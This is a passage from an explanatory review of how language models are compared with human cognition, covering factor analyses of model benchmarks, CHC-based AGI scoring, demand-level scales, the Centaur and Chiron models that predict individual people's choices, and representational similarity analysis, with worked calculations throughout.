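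Some of the variation may depend on whether a question has a right answer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on economic and financial decisions. In tasks about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. In tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer instead of the human one, possibly because developers can train a model towards correct probabilities but there is no correct level of risk tolerance to train towards. Telling the models to decide rationally also reduced their biases, so a bias measured under one prompt may be much smaller under another.

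## Ability scores set against human norms

People with large vocabularies also tend to do better than average at picturing rotated shapes, remembering lists and working quickly. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and much of the research on human intelligence starts from it. In people, the average correlation between two ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

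### How correlations become abilities

Psychologists explain these correlations with factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five. In the simplest version, a single general ability, g, contributes to every test in proportion to that test's loading.

When scores are measured in standard deviations, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a shape-rotation test has a loading of 0.6, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In this example, g explains 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores (0.8²) and 36% in rotation scores (0.6²). Across a whole set of tests, g usually explains 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

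When some tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone predicts, psychologists add a factor that affects only those tests, such as a memory factor for two memory tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with g at the top and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and short-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 of these broad abilities, including smell, touch and reaction speed.

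A factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it depends on who is in the group. An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor at all, and a mixed group can produce a very large one. Suppose half the models in a study are small and average 30% on each of two tests, while the other half are large and average 70%. Within each half, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the two tests are unrelated. Across all the models,

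correlation = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.80

where 20 is each half's distance from the overall average. A researcher would find a strong general ability, although a high score on one test is no guide to the other among models of the same size. Psychologists face a similar problem with children, who get better at almost everything as they grow, and deal with it by comparing children of the same age.

### Factors across models

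In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to scores on 27 tasks from 29 models dating from 2020 to early 2023. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, and the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.49 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions did better on reasoning but worse on language modelling.

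The three-factor model fitted the data badly (a CFI of 0.70, where 0.95 is the usual standard), as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models. A method better suited to small samples gave similar factors. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it and account for about 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. No other model scored above 1.04. The factor could therefore reflect anything OpenAI did differently when it trained those two.

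The final version of Ilić and Gignac's study, published in 2024, had a much larger sample of 591 models. The researchers started with 3,862 models listed on the website Hugging Face, many of them slightly altered copies of one another. They removed near-duplicates, then models with similar names and the same number of parameters. They grouped 12 tests from existing AI benchmarks under four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific subjects.

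The four-ability model did not produce a usable solution. A model with one general factor and a smaller factor combining reading and knowledge fitted acceptably. The general factor explained 66% of the variation and correlated at 0.54 with the language models' number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Results were similar with looser inclusion rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. This doesn't show whether the models are independent cases, because models with different names can come from the same base model. All three samples would contain such models, which share most of their training data and probably many of their strengths and weaknesses.

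*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* reports an even stronger general factor in a small set of more recent benchmarks. The table lists these results alongside the usual human figures.

| Group | Tests | Average correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Varied sets | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% by g |
| 29 models (Burnell and colleagues) | 27 | 0.56 | 82% by three factors |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 0.73 | 66% by the general factor |
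| 19 models (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*) | 5 | 0.82 (across 8 tests) | 90% by the largest component |

Part of the gap between people and models comes from the tests. Random error weakens correlations. The model tests were long and had a typical reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.75 in models (0.73 / 0.97) and from 0.475 to about 0.61 in people (0.475 / 0.775), so just over half of the gap remains. The model tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and similar tests correlate more strongly.

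Differences in model size and age probably also add to the general factor. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues found that removing the effect of size cut the share of variance explained by the largest dimension from 39% to 27%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the trend over time and still finds only positive correlations, so yearly progress can't be the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or "artificial achievement", meaning skill acquired by training on similar material.

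None of these studies gave its tests to people. Their factor names come from human psychology, but a model's factor score only shows where it ranks among other models, so it can't show how far the model is from a human score.

### Scoring models on the human list of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list as requirements for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This approach can reveal a weakness that all models share, which factor analysis across models cannot.

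The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score, and 100% counts as AGI.

The paper scores GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, both of which OpenAI has since replaced. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* describes typical systems from 2024 and 2025 as having a "jagged" profile, with strong knowledge but serious gaps elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. This finding covers only those systems, so later models need new tests.

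*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also separates the human theory from the decisions researchers made when applying it to AI. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone used it to judge AI, which is an advantage over a list drawn up for that purpose. But the theory doesn't specify how to adapt each test for a machine or how much each domain should count.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing long-term memories gets nine points for its speed, although it can't retain anything new between sessions. Reynolds doubts that such a system counts as generally intelligent. The objection matters for every total except 100%, where the weights make no difference because the system has full marks in every domain.

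### Why one total misleads

An IQ score also combines different abilities, but in people the combination is informative because the abilities tend to rise and fall together. If ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, the correlation between any one of them and the total is

√((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10) = 0.74

so someone with a high total is probably good at most of the ten. A model can combine abilities in ways that are almost unknown in people. Suppose a model is three human SDs above average in knowledge and three below in memory. Its average is zero, the same as a perfectly typical person's. With a human correlation of 0.5 between the two abilities, the Mahalanobis distance from the human average is

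D = √((3² + 3² + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 3) / (1 − 0.5²)) = 6

A model three SDs above average in both abilities would have a D of only 3.5, because people who are high on one tend to be high on the other. The total therefore does not show the differences between abilities that make a profile unlike a human one.

A total can still be useful for ranking models, whose scores correlate across abilities even more strongly than people's do. If all models score high on knowledge and low on memory, the one with the highest total is probably among the best models at both. But the ranking is of little use for comparing any of them with a person.

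### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the questions as well as the models. Of their 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unfamiliar a question is and how long a competent person takes to answer it. They separately record the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

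The researchers drew 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o used a written guide for each scale to rate every question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high).

One of the preprint's examples shows how the method works. Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, nothing is both a C and a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.) The preprint suggests a level of 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Suppose the other demands are low and the question has no answer options. A model's chance of success then depends mainly on its ability in logical reasoning:

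chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (demand − ability)))

Here s is how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. With s = 1.5, a model with an ability of 3.5 has a 32% chance of success, and one with an ability of 4.5 has a 68% chance. Improving either model's understanding of other minds would not change its chance.

A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, the researchers select questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, plot how often the model succeeds at each level, and fit a curve. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. On a test containing only level-5 questions, it would have answered under 40% correctly, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the question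 set, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an easy test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a hard one.

Each model's scores depend only on its own answers, so adding new models doesn't change them, as it could in a factor analysis. Comparing abilities with demands also shows how an average can mislead. In an example from the preprint, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its average ability of 2.25 exceeds the average demand of 1.25, but it will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

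### How well the scales predict success

The researchers trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular model would answer it correctly. They scored its predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

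In the supplement to the final version, published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single difficulty rating could predict as well as the full set of scales. When GPT-4o rated only each question's overall difficulty, the AUROC for familiar tasks was 0.73, well below that of the full set. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater barely changed the predictions, so they don't depend on one model's judgement.

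Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to come from the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is a different measure from accuracy and was for familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83.

The preprint covers 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions. The set had few questions at the top level and o1 answered 84% of all questions correctly, so measuring much stronger models requires harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a further guide for levels 5 to 10.

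The choice of scales limits what the method can measure. Zhou and colleagues regard working memory and processing speed as uninformative for AI, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives each a tenth of the total. None of the 18 scales measures whether a model retains information between sessions, so the method would miss the gap that worries Reynolds.

### The people behind the human norms

The value of a comparison with human norms depends on the human data, including who was tested. If a model scored 80% on a test where the general population averages 60% with an SD of 15 points, it would be ahead of about 91% of people. If well-educated adults average 75% with an SD of 10 points, the same score would put it ahead of only about 69% of them. A claim of "human-level" performance could use either group as its baseline.

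The number of people tested also matters. With an SD of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 19 points in each direction for five people, compared with 3 points for 100. With a small sample, a model could appear to score above or below humans because of who happened to take the test.

Combining norms for separate abilities can also produce a standard that few people meet. Suppose the standard in each of ten domains is the median score of well-educated adults, and scores in every pair of domains correlate at 0.5. The chance that one of these adults reaches the median in all ten is 1 / (10 + 1), or about 9%. Most well-educated adults would therefore fail the standard, as a model might.

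Zhou and colleagues' levels have a looser connection to people. As a rule of thumb,

share of people who would succeed at level l = 1 / 10^(l − 1)

so nearly everyone should manage level 1, one person in 100 level 3 and one in 10,000 level 5. This would put people and models on the same scale, but the researchers didn't test it by giving the questions to a sample of the population. Five of them rated 50 questions per scale to check the demand levels, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs. That is evidence that people and GPT-4o read the guides in the same way, and it leaves open how many people would answer correctly.

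One of the preprint's examples suggests that the rule can be far off. According to the preprint, a classic false-belief task, which asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved, may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, only one person in 1,000 would get it right, but in the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people answered 98% of questions about false-belief stories correctly. The scales can still predict which questions a model will fail, because that only requires higher levels to be harder for models, but they can't yet reliably show how a model compares with people.

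Testing conditions affect human scores as well. Zhou and colleagues' raters sometimes misunderstood words in a second language, lacked specialist knowledge or gave ratings they couldn't explain afterwards, possibly because they were tired. People taking a long ability test can have the same problems, so part of a model's advantage over them may come from their fatigue. The model's testing conditions need defining too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that *A Definition of AGI* doesn't specify whether success with the help of a prompt is enough. Researchers who report a model's best result from many prompts, but give people one set of instructions and one attempt, are comparing the model's best performance with people's typical performance.

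## Predicting individual people's responses

Norms describe groups, so a model could match them perfectly and still be unable to predict what any particular person will do. Some researchers test individual prediction by giving a model the first part of one person's session in an experiment and checking how well it predicts that person's next response.

### Scoring a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including each response a person could make. Researchers look up p, the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response, and calculate −ln p. This is 0 if the model was certain of the response, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The average over all T responses is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and lower is better:

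NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Suppose a person plays two slot machines and picks A, then A again, then B. A cautious model gave A probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, so the actual choices had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

NLL = (0.22 + 0.36 + 0.51) / 3 = 0.36

A model that always gives each machine a probability of 0.5 scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69, which is the chance level for two options. For k options, the chance level is ln k, or 1.10 for three. An overconfident model that always gave A a probability of 0.99 would score (0.01 + 0.01 + 4.61) / 3 = 1.54, much worse than chance, although it was right about two of the three choices.

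No model can reach 0 if people's choices are partly random. If someone picks A 80% of the time in no particular pattern, the best prediction is a probability of 0.8 for A on every trial, which on average scores

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

This limit is the noise ceiling for that person.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used this score to train a language model as well as to test it. They first assembled Psych-101, which contains trial-by-trial records of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory and category learning. They wrote a text version of each experiment, so that every session became a transcript with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and often its outcome.

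They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices in these transcripts and called the result Centaur. The training kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It took about five days on a single processor.

The researchers kept 10% of the people out of the training data and compared Centaur's predictions for them with those of Llama and of existing cognitive models. A cognitive model is a small set of equations for one kind of task, such as a rule that raises a slot machine's estimated value after a win. The researchers also tried three experiments that were not in Psych-101. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the experiments have different numbers of options.

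| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted people's responses better than the cognitive models did in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which means it typically assigned a probability of 64% (e^−0.44) to the response a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models.

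The new experiments differ in how closely they resemble those in Psych-101. Psych-101 includes the two-step task with spaceships that travel to planets, and the new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 also has games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It has no logical reasoning tasks, so the logical reasoning row is the best evidence that the training helps beyond familiar tasks.

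The cognitive models are a weaker baseline than they seem. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur, by contrast, can pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. In the game with three slot machines, the cognitive model used values fitted to a game with two, and it scored 0.98, not far from the chance level of 1.10. Comparing Centaur with Llama is fairer because both models received the same text.

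### Whether Centaur uses the task

A good score does not show which parts of the transcript a prediction depends on. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. It always did best with the original text, so it uses the rest of the transcript, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

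The false instruction is a weak test of understanding. The transcripts came from people who had never received it, and every choice other than J is evidence that the person isn't following it, so a model should keep predicting the person's usual behaviour. The choices-only test is more worrying because its text doesn't describe a task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur outperformed cognitive models on some tasks without any description of the task, but did worse on others when they removed the earlier choices. If someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that has learned only this gets a negative log-likelihood of 0.50 on a two-choice task, whatever the choices are about. A good predictor should use people's tendency to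 repeat themselves, but a score that comes from repetition is little evidence of how people solve the task.

Each of these studies covered only four tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They removed information in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained:

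retention = (ln k − NLL with information removed) / (ln k − NLL with the full text)

| Text given to the model | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague wording, such as "some points", in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

If a model scores 0.49 on a two-choice task with the full text, a retention of 0.84 corresponds to a score of 0.52, and a retention of −0.12 corresponds to 0.72, which is slightly worse than guessing. Most of the models' accuracy therefore depended on the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice. Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found.

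This is a good reply to the claim that such models ignore the task, but negative retention suggests a problem with the test. A model that had only lost useful information should fall to chance, not below it. The models were trained on complete transcripts, and they probably made confident mistakes on an unfamiliar kind of text. To find out how much people's earlier choices reveal on their own, researchers would have to train a model on only those choices. Oh and Gobet also tested smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself. They accept that the choices alone were enough on two of the tasks Xie and Zhu used, so habits may explain the scores on some tasks but not on most.

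Their second test shuffled the earlier trials. This barely affected the predictions in an odd-one-out task, where each trial is independent of the others. It did affect the predictions in a task about choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that had learned only general habits of repetition would be unlikely to distinguish between the two tasks.

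### Good predictions and poor simulations

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, choosing A for the first 55 trials and B for the remaining 45 because A has stopped paying. A program that always assigns 99% probability to repeating the last choice is right 98 times out of 99 and has an NLL of about 0.06. When the program plays by itself, it also switches about once in 100 trials, but at a time unrelated to the payoffs.

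Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this problem by adding its own choices to the transcript instead of a person's. In one game, machine A paid out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, and the two rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices in existing transcripts better than Llama did. But when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that now paid out less often. The transcripts for this game came from a simple learning program, so the prediction score is not evidence of how well Centaur predicts people. But people switch within several trials of a swap, so a run that never switches is unlike human play.

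The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and then settle on the better machine. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but its own choices did not show this pattern. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, which was not in Psych-101, people have to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck with old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

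These results and Binz and colleagues' own simulations can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In the simulated horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did when it was uncertain. In the two-step task, the simulated players included some who planned ahead, some who repeated whatever had just been rewarded and some who mixed the two, as human players do. But a model can match people's average earnings without changing its choices over time as people do. Similarly, the nearly human spread of Centaur's answers in BehaviorBench does not show how it adapts to feedback.

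One likely cause of the poor simulations is that Centaur was trained only on real people's transcripts. When it predicts a person's choices, the person's actual choice replaces each mistake in the transcript. When it plays alone, its mistakes stay there and affect its later choices, much as Gemma 2 copied its own errors in the n-back task.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of ordinary experiments. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 Science news article, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, far more than people can, and could be prompted to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond. Its digit recall is unsurprising because text versions of memory tasks leave the material in view and Centaur's attention mechanism can retrieve it, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*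 (2026) notes.

These failures barely weaken the claim that Centaur predicts choices in familiar experiments, but they are strong evidence against the claim that it can simulate people in any experiment that text can describe. A researcher who used Centaur to plan a memory study could get results that no human participant would produce.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that successful prediction is not explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mental mechanisms. Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories. They suggest using the models to estimate noise ceilings, because a large gap between Centaur's score and a theory's score shows that the theory has missed some regularity in people's behaviour.

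In one example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the explanation that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into equations and looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the equations did. In the examples they published, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. This improved the equations' score on a measure of fit from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5. This is only one case, but it produced an explanation that people can read and test.

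### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

Centaur is unusual because most researchers who use a language model in place of participants use an ordinary assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared assistants and reasoning models with the base models they came from. To do this, they built Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many people as Psych-101. It also covers more kinds of task and includes studies of child development and different cultures. In one experiment, people decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are real English words.

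The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two average NLLs divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Post-training made the fit to human responses worse by an average of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These averages are all below 0.2, which by convention is a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

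In the Qwen family, base models became better at predicting people with each generation, while the gap between base models and their instruction-trained versions widened:

| Generation | Worsening after post-training (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These figures come from one developer, so they don't show that the gap has grown everywhere.

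An obvious explanation is that post-training makes models' predictions too confident. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.70 has an average NLL of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 0.95, the NLL rises to 0.93, because the model now gives a probability of only 0.05 to the answer that 30% of people choose. Accuracy stays at 70%, since A is the most probable answer under both models.

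Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models were also less accurate. Greater certainty alone can't cause this, because accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability. Post-training must also have changed which option was most probable. Excess certainty may still account for part of the higher NLL.

The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's typical mistakes from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If most people get a puzzle wrong, a model that has learned to solve it will rate the right answer most likely and predict those people badly. The test format does not seem to explain the result, since post-trained models made worse predictions when given the chat formatting their developers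 provide.

In CogBench, post-training on human ratings was associated with slightly more human-like behaviour in the models' own choices. Psych-201 instead measures how well models predict people's choices, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

Training after the base stage can improve a model's fit to people. On Psych-201 tasks that it wasn't trained on, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10, 95% confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.48). This result also weakens the criticism that Centaur's success comes from quirks of its training data, because such quirks would probably help much less with new experiments. It doesn't address the objections about simulation, since the test again measured predictions from real people's transcripts.

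How well the training carries over to new experiments also depends on a model's size. Among the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, scores on Psych-101 ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, and the larger models had little advantage. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best. Only three of the 14 trained models predicted these experiments better than the best untrained model, Qwen3-14B, although all 14 had beaten it on Psych-101.

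### Personal details in the prompt

Persona prompts are an easier way to try to fit a general model to a particular person. Binz and colleagues added a short interview before each Psych-201 transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses and questionnaire results. The fit barely changed, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 depending on the model. The details were no more useful in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

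This doesn't contradict studies in which personas make a simulated population more realistic. Telling a model that some participants are 20 and others are 70 can add variety to its answers, even if the model is wrong about what each of them will do. Demographic details are also weak evidence about a single choice, and the transcript may make them redundant. After 30 gambles, a person's record reveals much more about their attitude to risk than their age does. (The type vectors used with economic games avoid part of this problem, because researchers choose them to fit each person's own moves.)

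A person's behaviour in another task might be better evidence about them. Psych-101 and Psych-201 cannot be used to test this, because neither follows the same people across experiments.

### Carrying a profile from one task to another

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, recruited 601 people in the United States and assigned each person two of four kinds of task: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding structure, and dealing with other people. Each kind had three tasks. The released data cover 591 people and 261,551 decisions.

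Cross-Centaur is a version of Qwen3-8B trained first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. It receives a description of one task, a person's choices in that task and a description of a second task. It predicts the same person's choices in the second task, one at a time.

To test whether the personal record mattered, the researchers replaced it with another person's record or removed it. The table gives the NLL for Cross-Centaur.

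| Second task | Same person's record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Finding structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Dealing with others | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The first two columns give the clearest comparison, because both prompts have the same format and differ only in whose choices they contain. For risks and delays, the right person's record lowered the NLL by 0.068, which raises the typical probability of the actual choice by about 7% (e^0.068 = 1.07). The gain was about 6% for tasks with other people, 2% for learning from rewards and less than 1% for finding structure. So a person's behaviour in one task gives some information about their behaviour in another, mainly about preferences, but not much. The gain may be small partly because Cross-Centaur also receives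 the person's earlier choices in the second task, which soon provide more direct evidence.

Predictions of a person's responses were better with a stranger's record in the prompt than with no record. That part of the improvement can't come from information about the person. It may come from general information about how people behave, or from a prompt that looks more like those in training.

When the researchers left a task out of the new training data, Cross-Centaur predicted people's responses better than the version trained only on Psych-101 in nine of 12 cases, but usually by less than 0.01. It did slightly worse on a gambling task, an odd-one-out task and a task about sharing money. Cross-Centaur also predicted a narrower range of performance on a slot-machine task than people showed, so it underestimates how much individuals differ.

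Chiron uses a wider range of personal records, including questionnaire answers, essays and social media posts. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) built it from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained it on several tasks together, including estimating a person's scores on 109 constructs, such as conscientiousness and anxiety, and predicting answers withheld from that person's record. Chiron uses the same internal summary of the person for both tasks, so what it learns about traits can affect its predictions.

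To illustrate this, the researchers wrote notes about an invented person's daily routine and changed three habits from disorganised to organised, one at a time. Chiron's estimate of conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose in steps from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. The original Qwen model's prediction stayed close to 1 until the third change, then jumped to 4.96. Chiron's gradual response seems more sensible, but nobody can check it because the person doesn't exist.

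Chiron's estimates of real people's scores, based on their writing, had an average correlation of 0.39 with the scores those people gave themselves. The correlations for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the original Qwen model were 0.32 to 0.35.

Ye and colleagues also trained Chiron to simulate groups of participants with a realistic spread of answers. This spread affects how large an experiment's effect appears. If a treatment raises ratings by half a point and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the effect is d = 0.5. If simulated participants' ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the same half point becomes d = 2. In 15 new studies, the average error in d was 0.22 for Chiron, 0.80 for the original Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three frontier models, so even a very capable model can greatly exaggerate an experiment's effect.

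For individual answers, the researchers measured accuracy instead of NLL. Across 29 datasets, mostly questionnaires, Chiron correctly predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers, compared with 38.2 to 41.8% for the other four models. It was the most accurate model on 28 of the 29. Part of this lead may come from learning how people in general answer these questions, since Chiron had trained on other people's answers in 25 of the datasets. Always predicting the most common answer to each question would be a useful baseline, but the main comparison includes only language models.

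Ye and colleagues left the four remaining sets out of the prediction training, so these sets are a better test of whether Chiron can apply a profile to new questions. Its accuracy on them was 39.1%, compared with 37.0% for the best of the other models. This lead of about 2 percentage points was smaller than its lead of about 10 on the familiar sets. Even the four sets may not have been completely new to Chiron, because three of the four questionnaires also appear among the sources for its trait-estimation task.

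## Similarity judgements and the structure of concepts

Test writers chose most of the axes in the earlier comparisons. Researchers can also look for axes in judgements about which things are alike. For example, someone who groups a strawberry with a lime rather than a fire engine is grouping by kind rather than colour. With enough such judgements, researchers can work out which qualities influence a person's or a model's judgements without asking about those qualities directly.

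### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

The standard method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* to help neuroscientists relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. Researchers build a table for each system, with the same objects along the top and down the side. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between two objects. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains that the diagonal cells are 0 because they compare an object with itself. The halves on either side of the diagonal mirror each other, so a table of four objects gives only one value for each of the six pairs.

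Suppose the objects are a strawberry, a lime, a red fire engine and a green tractor. People compare both kind and colour, and each difference adds one point to their dissimilarity rating. Model A compares only kind, and model B compares only colour.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, lime | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strawberry, fire engine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strawberry, tractor | 2 | 1 | 1 |
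| Lime, fire engine | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lime, tractor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine, tractor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second step is to correlate the columns. For people and model A,

r = 0.67 / √(1.33 × 1.33) = 0.50

where 0.67 is the sum of the products of the two columns' deviations from their averages, and each 1.33 is the sum of one column's squared deviations. Model B also gets 0.50. The two models are equally similar to people overall, yet they have no quality in common, and their correlation with each other is −0.50.

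The result also depends on which objects are compared. If all four were red, such as a strawberry, a cherry, a fire engine and a bus, colour would make no difference to anyone's judgements. Model A would then match people perfectly, and model B's table would contain only zeros.

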